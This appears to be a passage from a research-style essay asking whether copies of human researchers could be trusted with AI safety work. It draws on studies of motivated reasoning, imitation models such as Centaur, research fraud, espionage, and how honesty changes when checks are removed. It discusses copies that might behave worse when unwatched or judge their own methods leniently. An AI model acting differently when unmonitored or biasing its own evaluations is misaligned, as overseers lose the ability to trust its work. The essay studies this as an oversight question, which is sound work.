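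Another experiment varied when people learned which side they were on. Among pairs who knew before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who found out afterwards. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen as they read and decided what was important. Telling people about the bias didn't help, though it made them expect it in their opponents. But when participants also had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the share of pairs failing to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

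Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 working auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half imagined that they worked for another firm that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. The exercise was hypothetical, so it left out the lawsuits that restrain real auditors and the long friendships with clients that may influence them.

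A copy could be biased even with no salary to protect and no career to advance. The auditors had nothing to gain from the imaginary company either, and taking its side for a few minutes was enough to shift their judgment. A copy of a researcher starts with years of her loyalties. If it knows that it is a copy, it may care less about her next promotion, but only if she would also care less after learning that she was a copy.

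### A researcher judges her own method

Suppose a safety researcher has spent two years on a method for detecting whether an AI system is lying. Her lab will adopt it if it gives the right answer for at least 80% of test systems. She tries it on 20 systems, and it is right about 14 of them, or 70%.

She is disappointed and looks closely at the six failures. In three of them she finds real problems with the test, perhaps a corrupted log or a badly worded question, so she excludes them. The method has now succeeded on 14 systems out of 17, or 82%, and passes. She has told no lies and could defend each exclusion to a colleague, but she never checked the 14 successes with the same care. If half of those tests had similar problems, as half of the failures did, a fair count would be seven successes out of ten, which brings the method back to 70%.

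Her perfect copy, with the same history and the same results, is just as likely to do the same thing. Rest doesn't help, because she did this while wide awake, and a fresh mind may even be better at finding reasons in its own favour. Her mistake is closer to a triggered failure than a random lapse, since the situation itself, in which her own method falls just short, pushes her in one direction. Asking more copies of her won't cancel out the bias, because they all share it.

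Restarts offer a partial remedy. The laboratory could start a copy from before she had the idea and show it the results without naming the method. This resembles letting the bargainers read the file before they knew their side. It works best for commitments she acquired recently and the laboratory can identify. However, the earlier copy would lack two years of relevant knowledge and might still recognise an approach that appeals to her. She may also have joined the laboratory because she already believed in its plan, and no convenient starting point predates that belief. Making the copy list the weaknesses in its own case is easier, and the bargaining results suggest it could help a lot. But nobody has shown that it works as well for a scientist defending years of work as for a student defending a role.

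This failing is a problem for proposals to have copies do AI safety research. Such research often ends in a judgment about whether a method works well enough to rely on, and the copies would often be judging their own work or the original's. Motivated reasoning does the most damage where evidence is ambiguous and mistakes take a long time to show, and both are common in this field. People can also do it without being dishonest, so vetting that looks for people who would knowingly betray a trust could miss it.

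### Do existing imitations have human faults?

All of this follows from the definition of a perfect copy. Existing imitations are far from perfect, but they show which human faults a machine easily learns from records of behaviour.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example from chess. It describes Maia, a set of programs trained on millions of online games, with a separate version for each of nine skill levels. Ordinary chess programs look for the best move, while Maia predicts the move a player of a given level would make, including the bad ones. It matched about half of people's moves, more than ordinary chess programs did even when weakened to human strength. So a machine could learn characteristic mistakes from records alone, at least in a game where the whole situation is visible on the board.

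In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried something similar for psychology as a whole. They further trained Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, on more than ten million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. For people whose choices weren't in the training data, the resulting model, Centaur, typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

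Centaur did pick up some human limitations. In one experiment, people tried to predict the choices of other people and of an artificial player in simple economic games, and they struggled with the artificial player. Centaur was also less accurate on the artificial player, correctly predicting 35% of its responses and 64% of the human ones.

But predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like the person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one of two options is usually rewarded, until the odds suddenly reverse. A model that repeats the last choice will predict a sensible player well, because sensible players mostly stick with what works. When the same model plays alone, it keeps choosing the losing option after the reversal. Centaur, responding to its own earlier choices, adapted only weakly to the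 reversal, and in some runs it never switched.

In a card-sorting test that wasn't part of its training, Centaur also made many more errors than people do, both by clinging to an old rule and by losing track of the right one. A laboratory that relied on the person's error rate would be badly misled, though a casual observer might take the errors for a human weakness because people make both kinds. The two teams disagree about one task, which measures how people explore unfamiliar options. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored about as much as people when it ran on its own, but Namazova and colleagues, using a different measure, found that its behaviour differed substantially from people's.

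Centaur also lacked other human limits. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They also found that it could respond in a millisecond if told to, O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science*. There is no reason to expect a model trained on written records of choices to acquire a limit that the records don't show.

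Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how to interpret these results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that matches people's behaviour also shares the mechanisms of their thought, while *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) cites Centaur's transfer between tasks as a reason to use such models to predict how people understand code. The mechanism wouldn't matter in a perfect copy, but it matters a great deal in a real imitator, whose faults may appear in different situations from the person's if a different mechanism produces them.

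Language models can also show motivated reasoning when given a persona, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to read data on gun control correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. Instructions meant to remove the bias mostly failed. People err in the same direction, but the models may have learned how people expect a partisan to reason, which could be a caricature of how any particular partisan does. The experiment is also weak evidence about subtler interests, such as a scientist's attachment to her own method.

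Imitations of specific people are a closer test, and the results depend heavily on the questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model matched their answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, ran a harder test with "digital twins", language models meant to answer as a particular person would. They built the twins from people's earlier answers to about 500 questions, then compared twins and people across 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. In later work on the same data, the team listed excessive rationality as one of the twins' distortions.

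So these twins would be a poor guide to one researcher's particular weaknesses. They tend to replace what is specific to her with what is typical of people like her, or of the underlying language model. They may well be less biased than she is on some questions, but then her record wouldn't be evidence of how they behave.

Maia's makers also decided which human faults to leave out. They discarded moves players made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because people in a hurry play almost at random. A laboratory could do the same for tiredness by leaving out whatever a researcher did after her eighth hour at work. It couldn't do this for motivated reasoning, because nothing in her records marks the decisions in which she reasoned toward the answer she wanted.

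## How often do vetted people betray a trust, and what can vetting show?

A researcher can mean well and still miss a bug because she is tired, or talk herself into believing that her method works, but some people do wrong knowingly. A laboratory would copy someone it already trusts, so it needs to know how often such people turn out to have faked results or sold secrets, and how much it can learn about one candidate by vetting.

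### What scientists admit

In *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, Fanelli (2009) pooled surveys that asked scientists about misconduct. In seven surveys about the respondents' own behaviour, an average of 1.97% admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. In twelve surveys about colleagues, 14.12% knew of someone who had.

The first figure is probably too low. A scientist's career depends on a reputation for honesty, so guilty people have a strong reason to deny misconduct and innocent people have no reason to confess. Only 1.06% said yes when the questions used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", perhaps because people who had "improved" their data didn't think of it as false. The figure for colleagues could be too high, since several people may report the same case. One survey avoided this by asking a single researcher in each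 department about the previous three years, and 5.2% had seen fabrication or falsification. That survey may have missed some cases, though, because one person rarely knows everything that goes on in a department.

Official findings are far rarer. Fanelli cites estimates that the US government had confirmed fraud by about one scientist in 10,000, or one in 100,000 by a different count. If the surveys are roughly right, 200 to 2,000 scientists would admit to misconduct for every one with confirmed fraud.

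Newer surveys disagree widely. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands and estimated that 8.3% had fabricated or falsified something in the previous three years. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) found that only 0.2% to 0.3% of 7,291 respondents admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Much of the gap probably comes from how the surveys asked, since dishonesty is very unlikely to be thirty times as common among Dutch researchers as among Norwegian ones.

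The Dutch survey used randomised response, a method that lets people confess without exposing themselves. In a simple version, each person secretly rolls a die, says yes if it shows a one, and otherwise answers truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is a confession, but researchers expect about a sixth of innocent people to say yes and can correct the total for that.

But some people don't follow the instructions. Suppose 6,000 people take part, none has ever faked anything, and 5% answer at random. About 1,100 will say yes instead of the expected 1,000, and the researchers will calculate a misconduct rate of 2%. *Nothing but the truth?* describes similar inflation in a related method when the true rate is close to zero. The estimate falls, however, if innocent people refuse to say yes when the die requires it. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, compared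 people's answers about cheating at dice games with how much they had actually cheated, and found that two common versions of randomised response were no more accurate than direct questions.

So the Dutch figure may be too high, while the Norwegian one is very likely too low. As far as anyone could calculate, only about a fifth of the researchers invited in each country took part, and people with something to hide may have stayed away. It seems reasonable to think a few per cent of researchers have knowingly falsified something, but these surveys can't distinguish 2% from 8%.

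These figures are shares of people, so they don't give the chance of misconduct per decision. A laboratory that picked a researcher at random would have perhaps a few per cent chance of copying someone who had faked data, and Fanelli notes that known offenders have usually done it more than once. Lesser faults would be much harder to avoid, since Gopalakrishna and colleagues found that 51.3% of respondents frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice, such as not reporting a study's flaws or citing selectively. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed about 4,700 researchers in five countries and found that many had used such practices but few did so systematically.

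### Spies and nuclear insiders

Governments vet people for secret work more strictly than universities vet researchers, and known betrayals are much rarer. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) counts 209 Americans known to have committed espionage or related offences, or about three a year. This doesn't give a rate for people with security clearances, because some offenders never had one and the number of clearance holders has changed. But if all of them had come from a constant workforce of one million, each member would have had about a one in 11,000 chance of becoming a known offender over a 30-year career.

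The true figure is higher, because the count leaves out spies who were never caught and cases that never became public. A list of known spies can't show how much higher. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, spied for 20 years before his arrest.

Most of these people didn't need a manipulator to get them to start. Among the 67 who began after 1989, 60% volunteered and 68% received no payment. Half were at least 40 when they began, so many had probably worked for a long time without betraying anyone.

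*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes an insider who set off explosives on a nuclear reactor's steel pressure vessel, apparently to send a message to management. It also reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Thefts by insiders may still be rare. Because outsiders can hardly reach the material, insiders could commit all the thefts even if 99,999 employees in 100,000 were honest. The number of incidents is also uncertain. Nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety failures, but Bunn and Sagan found no comparable sharing of reports on security.

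Removals from personnel reliability programmes, which monitor people who work with nuclear weapons, are also not a reliable measure of how often vetted people betray a trust. A supervisor may remove a heavy drinker who would never have betrayed anyone and miss a careful traitor. A high removal rate could result from risky staff or from strict supervisors.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames passed a polygraph test when he joined the CIA full-time in 1962, aged 20. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signs while someone answers questions, and the examiner looks for changes that might indicate lying. Ames began spying for the Soviet Union 23 years after joining.

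The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) lists many warning signs from those 23 years, none of which pointed clearly to disloyalty. Ames drank heavily, left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train and failed to report a romance with a foreign diplomat. Notes about his drunkenness went into a security file, but apparently not to his supervisors. In 1983, the CIA put him in charge of a counterintelligence branch, where he could look up every operation involving Soviet intelligence officers.

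By early 1985 Ames was getting divorced and worrying about debt. On 16 April he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with an envelope for the senior officer of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. In it he described two or three people who had offered to spy for the CIA, and asked for $50,000. He believed the KGB already controlled these people, so he thought the information was worthless and saw the sale as a clever one-time swindle. The KGB paid him in May. In June, unprompted, he handed over documents identifying more than ten important CIA and FBI sources. Soviet authorities later executed several of them. Ames told the committee's chairman, "I'm still puzzled as to what took me to the next steps."

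Ames took a routine polygraph in May 1986. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him, and explained that he was nervous about being approached in Rome, his next posting. The examiner repeated the questions and passed him. When FBI specialists studied the charts in 1993, they also saw signs of deception in his answers about disclosing secrets.

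In 1989 Ames bought a $540,000 house with cash, on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague who knew that his wife's family wasn't rich reported his sudden wealth that November. An investigator found three large cash transactions, then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. Ames took a second polygraph test in April 1991. The examiner didn't have the results of a new background investigation, in which one co-worker had said that it wouldn't be surprising if Ames turned out to be a spy. Ames showed signs of deception about foreign contacts, but the CIA's examiners passed him again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (1994). The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

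The CIA had meanwhile suspected someone else. The same investigator had spent a year investigating another officer in the division, who had trouble with polygraph tests and spent far more than the job paid. That officer's money came from a spouse's inheritance, which was roughly the false explanation Ames gave for his own. The CIA nevertheless took the officer off sensitive operations. In a related inquiry, the investigator considered 90 employees and identified ten suspects, but complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that no one stood out.

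### Ten spies among ten thousand

The CIA made avoidable mistakes, but screening for rare betrayals would be difficult even without them. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. It assumes a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen spy looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be for someone to fail.

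| | Easy to fail | Hard to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | about 1 in 1,245 |

On the first setting, 80% of spies fail, compared with 16% of loyal employees. A failed test therefore makes the odds that someone is a spy five times higher. But the odds were 1 to 999 before the test, so they rise only to about 1 to 200. On the second setting, nearly all the loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies.

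The council thought real polygraph screening was less accurate than this. It concluded that the test might still deter people and prompt some to confess, as long as they believe it works, but that agencies shouldn't rely on it to detect spies. Ames's case is slight evidence for deterrence, since he later said he might not have started spying in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year.

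Combining several kinds of evidence ought to work better. The council agreed in principle but found no serious research on how to do it. In 1991 the CIA had a colleague's tip, bank records and a doubtful polygraph result for the same man, and failed to combine them.

The table also shows that passing adds little. A laboratory that hired from this workforce at random, without testing anyone, would avoid a spy 999 times in 1,000. Hiring someone who passed the harder-to-fail test raises this to about 1,244 times in 1,245. Nearly all the confidence comes from the rarity of spies, so an employer who credits its test for their absence is likely to trust the test too much.

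### What twenty clean years prove

A long record of good conduct seems like better evidence than an afternoon with a polygraph. Suppose that someone has the same chance p of a serious incident in each of n periods, and that the periods are independent. The probability of no incidents at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

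(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95% upper limit because anyone with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record.

For twenty years without an incident, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of 15% a year. The exact limit is 13.9%, or about one incident every seven years. Ames had gone 23 years without spying, a record compatible with a rate as high as about one incident every eight years by the same calculation.

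Most people with twenty clean years are much safer than this upper limit suggests. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 has a one-in-seven chance of betraying the employer each year and that the others never would. After twenty clean years, the chance that an employee is dangerous falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 22,000. But if the dangerous employee's chance of betrayal is only 1% a year, he has an 82% chance of staying clean for twenty years, so a clean record does little to rule out people who would offend that rarely.

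The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any incident. If the employer catches only half of them, twenty clean years are compatible with a rate twice as high, about one incident every three and a half years. The problem is far worse for research fraud. If only one case in 200 leads to a confirmed finding, a scientist could fake data every year for twenty years and still have a 90% chance of avoiding one. Ames appeared loyal for nine years while he was spying.

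It may also be better to count someone's opportunities to profit from betrayal than her years of service. Someone who has never had the chance to steal anything valuable hasn't shown that she wouldn't. If a researcher has had only five real opportunities to profit from betraying her laboratory, and turned them all down, the upper limit on her chance of betrayal is 45% per opportunity, even if she has also worked thousands of ordinary days.

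She also compiled her record under supervision, knowing that colleagues might notice a betrayal and that her employer could dismiss her. Her twenty years therefore put an upper limit only on how often she would betray a trust when watched. They include no situations in which she was sure nobody would ever find out, so the upper limit for those is 100%. She may well be just as honest there, but her record can't show it. If her copy would mostly work unwatched, the record doesn't cover most of the copy's work. Measuring how much supervision changes people's conduct requires experiments, because a record made entirely under supervision contains no unsupervised behavior for comparison.

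### Knowing someone's character

People usually trust a colleague because they know what she cares about, how she explains her decisions and what she did when honesty went against her interests, rather than because they have counted her years without an incident. If she once reported a mistake that nobody else would have found in her best-known paper, they learn more about her from that than from a thousand days without a theft. Knowing why someone behaves well can also help predict what she would do in situations she has never faced, which a count of incidents can't do.

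This is a good reply to anyone who takes the 3/n limit as a realistic estimate of a well-known person's risk. Knowledge of character can justify much more confidence than the limit alone does. How much more depends on how well people can judge character, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In the Dutch survey, researchers who more strongly endorsed the norms of science were less likely to report fabrication or falsification. The odds were about a fifth lower for each standard deviation of endorsement, which would reduce a risk of 8.3% to about 6.7%. They were more than a third lower for each standard deviation in how likely researchers thought reviewers were to detect wrongdoing, which would reduce the same risk to about 5.4%. Both estimates are imprecise, and people who have faked data may also lie about their values. Still, professed values seem to be a real but weak guide, and expecting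 to get caught mattered at least as much.

A questionnaire is a poor substitute for knowing someone well, and the Ames case partly supports this. The colleague who reported him knew the couple and their finances, and so noticed what two polygraph tests missed. But this was knowledge of his circumstances, and it came four years after he started spying. Before 1985 his colleagues knew him as a drinker who put off his paperwork, which also described plenty of loyal officers. His supervisors in New York had given him the best ratings of his career.

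Ames's case also shows that character may not determine what someone will do. His character had been much the same for 23 years before debt and divorce put him in a new situation, and even later he couldn't explain why he continued once he had the $50,000. A perfect copy made in 1984 would have had every disposition he had when he entered the embassy a year later. It might never have acted on them, since a copy has no divorce settlement to pay. But it could face other pressures that he never faced, and his colleagues would have had even less idea how he would respond to those.

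People sometimes report dispositions that their records don't show. Fanelli describes a survey of trainee biomedical researchers in San Diego, in which 4.9% admitted having modified results, while 81% said they would select, omit or invent data if it helped them get funding or a publication. Selecting data is much less serious than inventing it, so the second figure doesn't mean that four in five were potential frauds. But a laboratory that looked only at their past conduct would have greatly underestimated how many were willing to do at least one of these things.

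Character evidence therefore helps most when the copy's job resembles situations in which others have seen the person tested. A laboratory should look especially for times when she could have profited from dishonesty, believed that nobody would find out, and behaved well anyway. Those occasions are the hardest to learn about because she was usually the only one there.

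## How much of people's good conduct depends on being checked?

The researcher's record can't show how she behaves when she is certain nobody will find out. Studies of other people can at least show how much conduct usually changes when checks are added or removed, and how honest a group is when nobody can tell which members cheated.

### Trust and assurance

Someone who calls a colleague trustworthy may be relying on his character or on his circumstances. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) distinguishes trust from assurance. Assurance means expecting someone to behave well because his incentives make that the sensible choice. Trust means expecting it because of the kind of person he seems to be, when the available information doesn't settle the matter. A customer who leaves a watch with a long-established jeweller has assurance, because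 the jeweller would lose far more than the watch is worth by stealing it. A swimmer who leaves a watch with a stranger on a beach must rely on trust.

Yamagishi and Yamagishi argued that people who deal with the same partners for years can cooperate without thinking much about each other's character, since a cheat would lose the relationship. They expected such networks to matter more in Japan than in the United States. In their survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans, the Americans expressed more trust in people generally, while the Japanese saw more advantage in dealing through personal connections. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't show which country's people are more honest. But it suggests that a society can run smoothly on this kind of assurance even if its members don't have much trust in strangers.

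The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that to trust a colleague is to believe he has his own reasons to look after your interests, usually because he wants the relationship to last. Yamagishi and Yamagishi would therefore classify much of what Hardin called trust as assurance. According to an article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens, Hardin's account is hard to apply to machines because they don't care about family, friends or status. A perfect copy of a person would act as though it cared about whatever the person cares about. But once it had worked out that it was a copy, it might act like someone who has just learned that she has no job or reputation left to lose.

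In an ordinary workplace, people rarely need to say whether they trust a colleague's character or the checks on him. He has a decent character, a salary he wants to keep and a manager who reads the accounts, and each is a reason to expect him to behave well. Most people who call him trustworthy would probably say they mean his character, but they formed that opinion while the salary and the manager were in place. To find out how much character and checks each contribute to good conduct, someone has to change the checks while keeping the same people.

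### Diplomats who didn't have to pay

Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could park illegally in New York without paying fines. The police ticketed their cars, but the city could not collect the money because of diplomatic immunity, and the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in about five years. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used the city's records to compare officials from 149 countries who did similar jobs in the same part of town.

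Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid parking tickets each per year, and Egypt's averaged 141. For 22 countries, including Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan, the average rounds to zero. Some of these countries had such small missions that their two reserved parking spaces may have been enough. Turkey's diplomats got many tickets but paid them, even though nobody could force them to.

Then the city gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by about 98%, and Egypt's average dropped from 141 a year to one every three years. Fisman and Miguel estimated that diplomats from a country like Norway had about 80% fewer violations than those from a country like Nigeria. Enforcement therefore made more difference than a very large gap in national norms.

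This doesn't mean that 98% of the diplomats needed enforcement, because a minority of them committed most of the violations. *Caught in the Act but not Punished* (Jensenius and Wood, 2016) reanalysed individual records from the years without enforcement. Of the 516 diplomats from countries with a strong rule of law, 92% never left a ticket unpaid, compared with 61% of those from countries whose elites are used to impunity and about 78% overall. These shares are probably too high, because the individual records contain only about 18,000 tickets. Many cars belonged to missions rather than to named people, and not all names were matched, so some diplomats with no unpaid tickets on record may have had some. The national totals don't have this problem, and they still show zero unpaid tickets for diplomats from Norway and Sweden.

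Fear of punishment by their own governments probably doesn't explain why some diplomats obeyed the parking rules in New York. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking there, most of them about the problem in general. Diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting also didn't leave any sooner. This evidence doesn't rule out private warnings from ambassadors.

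### Do norms wear away?

Violations rose the longer diplomats stayed in the city. The proportional rise was steepest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level, and almost all of it happened before enforcement began. Jensenius and Wood call this "constraint decay". Diplomats arrive with the habit of paying fines, and the habit weakens a little each time they leave one unpaid and nothing happens, or see that nothing happens to colleagues who never pay.

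If this is right, a person's conduct in the first month after checks are removed would be a poor guide to her conduct in the second year, even if she had a good record before. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Jensenius and Wood's comparison of newcomers with long-stayers is partly between different people, and those who stay for years may differ from those who soon go home. When Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with himself at other times, the extra rise among those from less corrupt countries was no longer statistically significant.

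Any decline in good conduct also seems to have affected few people. Only about 39 of the 516 diplomats from strong rule-of-law countries left a ticket unpaid during the period the records cover, and only four averaged more than one unpaid ticket a month.

How long a copy has gone without checks depends on what it remembers. If its makers restart it every morning from the same history, it never builds up months of experience of getting away with things, and its habits stay as they were when it was made. A copy that keeps its memories, or reads notes left by earlier sessions, could behave worse over time, as the diplomats did.

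### Callers who could invent donors

Diplomats knew that the law had changed, but employees in an experiment described in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) had to work out for themselves that nobody was checking. A fundraising company with 16 call centres paid its callers a bonus for pledges, so they could earn more by inventing donors. To discourage this, head office rang back a sample of donors and deducted any pledge that turned out to be false.

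At four of the centres, the company secretly raised its checks to 25% of pledges but reported only some of the results. To the callers and their supervisors, it looked as if head office was checking 10%, 5%, 2% or none of them. Nagin and colleagues counted a pledge as suspicious if the phone number was dead or the supposed donor denied having promised anything.

At the centre where callers stopped hearing about false pledges, 39 surveyed employees made 81 suspicious pledges in the first week and 124 in the second. Sixteen of them, about 40%, made more than before. But nine of the 27 employees at the centre where the visible rate stayed at 10% also made more, so much of the movement was ordinary fluctuation, and the 40% cannot be taken as the share of people who cheat once the checks stop.

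Callers' behavior after getting away with a false pledge is more informative. In the first weeks, each suspicious pledge that went unreported was followed by about 1.3 more suspicious pledges the next week, while reported ones had no such effect. Part of this pattern reflects habitual cheats, who have more unreported pledges to begin with. But when Nagin and colleagues used only the differences that the experiment had created, and compared callers with themselves over time, they still found an increase of about 0.7.

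Callers noticed the change within a week or two, probably by talking to each other. Nagin and colleagues estimated that, under the old rate of 10%, someone who invented four pledges a week would have had a clean report one week in four. Three such callers would all have had clean reports only 1.6% of the time, so if they compared notes and found that they all did, they had good reason to suspect a change.

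Cheating also varied widely between employees. In a typical week the median employee made almost no suspicious pledges, while someone near the top of the range made about three to ten. Some callers fit fairly well the description of what Nagin and colleagues call a "rational cheater", who cheats whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Economists often assume that every employee is like this, but many of the callers seem to have had a conscience that kept them honest at any rate of checking the company tried.

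After getting away with a false pledge, employees who thought the company treated them well made about 0.9 more false pledges the next week, compared with 1.6 for the rest. Having more to lose probably doesn't explain the difference. Callers who said they would struggle to find another job should have been the most afraid of dismissal, yet their false pledges increased more than those of callers who expected to find one easily.

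The company had high staff turnover, and callers spoke to each donor only once, so loyalty had little chance to develop. A safety researcher who believes in her laboratory's purpose would probably respond less to a loss of checks. But the callers had seemed like ordinary, reasonably honest employees until the reports stopped, and their employer couldn't have told from the earlier records which of them would change.

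### Audits that left most of the money missing

Checks don't always work as well as they did on the diplomats. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money, typically around $8,800, more than a village's ordinary annual budget. He told a random selection of them that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Afterwards his engineers dug samples out of the roads, priced the materials and asked villagers what workers had earned. They compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent.

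The certainty of being audited reduced the missing share of spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such experiments. More than two-thirds of the loss therefore remained even when officials knew that auditors were coming.

One reason is that the auditors mostly found faults in procedure rather than proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare, so the main threat was the embarrassment of hearing the findings read out at a village meeting. A parking ticket, by contrast, is proof of the offence, and losing the plates followed almost automatically. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so they may have been replacing corruption that auditors would notice with a kind they wouldn't.

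Olken's result can't show what would happen without any checks, because even the villages outside the audit group had some chance of an audit, and project leaders there had to account for their spending at public meetings. He also tried to strengthen those meetings by inviting more villagers and collecting anonymous comments, but this had little effect on average. In a later paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that the villagers' scrutiny substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but not where there was one. An institution therefore can't work out the combined effect of its checks by adding up what each would achieve alone, and losing one may do less harm than it expects if another compensates.

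### When checking backfires

Checking makes some people behave worse. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports an experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored some of the students for mistakes. Monitoring improved the work only when the penalties were harsh, but it made punctuality substantially worse either way. The researchers think the students were retaliating for being distrusted.

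About 10% of the students stole, and monitoring made no difference to that. The researchers were monitoring mistakes, not theft, so the result shows that monitoring one part of the job did not make students more honest in an unmonitored part. The researchers did not test whether students would still steal if theft were monitored.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found a similar resentment in a laboratory game. One player decided how much to give to another, who could first insist on a small minimum. The minimum stopped the most selfish players from giving nothing, but many others gave less to someone who had insisted on it than to someone who had left the choice to them.

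These effects are real but fairly small, and they concern lateness and generosity rather than serious wrongdoing. They are a reason to check people tactfully and to avoid checks that annoy people and catch little. Given the evidence from the parking tickets and the invented donors, it would be rash to conclude that people behave better when nobody checks them.

### Honesty in private

There is nevertheless much evidence that people cheat less than they safely could. In a standard experiment, each person rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can prove that any particular person lied, but too many sixes in a large group show that some people did.

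Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They put the results on a scale where 0 is what an entirely honest group would earn and 1 is what a group would earn if everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234. If a die roll paid a dollar per spot, people would earn about $4.09 on average at that level, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed the maximum. With a coin toss, about 23% of those who could gain by lying would have done so, assuming that nobody lied to earn less.

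So people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes from a few cents to as much as $50 made hardly any difference, and people who reported many times lied somewhat less than those who reported once. These results show no decay like that among the diplomats, though an hour in a laboratory is much shorter than a posting to New York.

Abeler and colleagues then ran their own experiments to find out why people hold back from lying. When the experimenters could see the true result on a computer, people lied less, even though the procedure protected their anonymity. When high results were more common, so that claiming one looked less suspicious, the share of people who overstated their result rose by almost 30 percentage points. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. So even in private, some of their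 restraint depends on what an observer would think.

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested honesty outside the laboratory in *Civic honesty around the globe*, using 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 40 countries. An assistant handed each one to an employee at a bank, hotel, post office or similar place, claimed to have found it in the street and hurried off. The wallets were transparent and contained a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45.

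Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tested wallets containing $94.15. Employees contacted the owner of 72% of these, compared with 46% of the wallets without money in those countries. Security cameras, bystanders and lost-property laws explained little of the difference. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Members of the public had predicted that larger sums would make people less honest, and even leading economists did not expect the increase.

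This is good evidence that conscience can grow faster than temptation, at least over this range. It is less clear how many people were dishonest. Some employees may have failed to write an email out of laziness, and most of those who ignored an empty wallet had nothing to gain. They also weren't acting in complete secrecy, because the person who handed over the wallet could have come back to ask about it. National rates ranged from 14% to 76%, and differences in wealth don't explain most of that spread.

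### Is there such a thing as an honest person?

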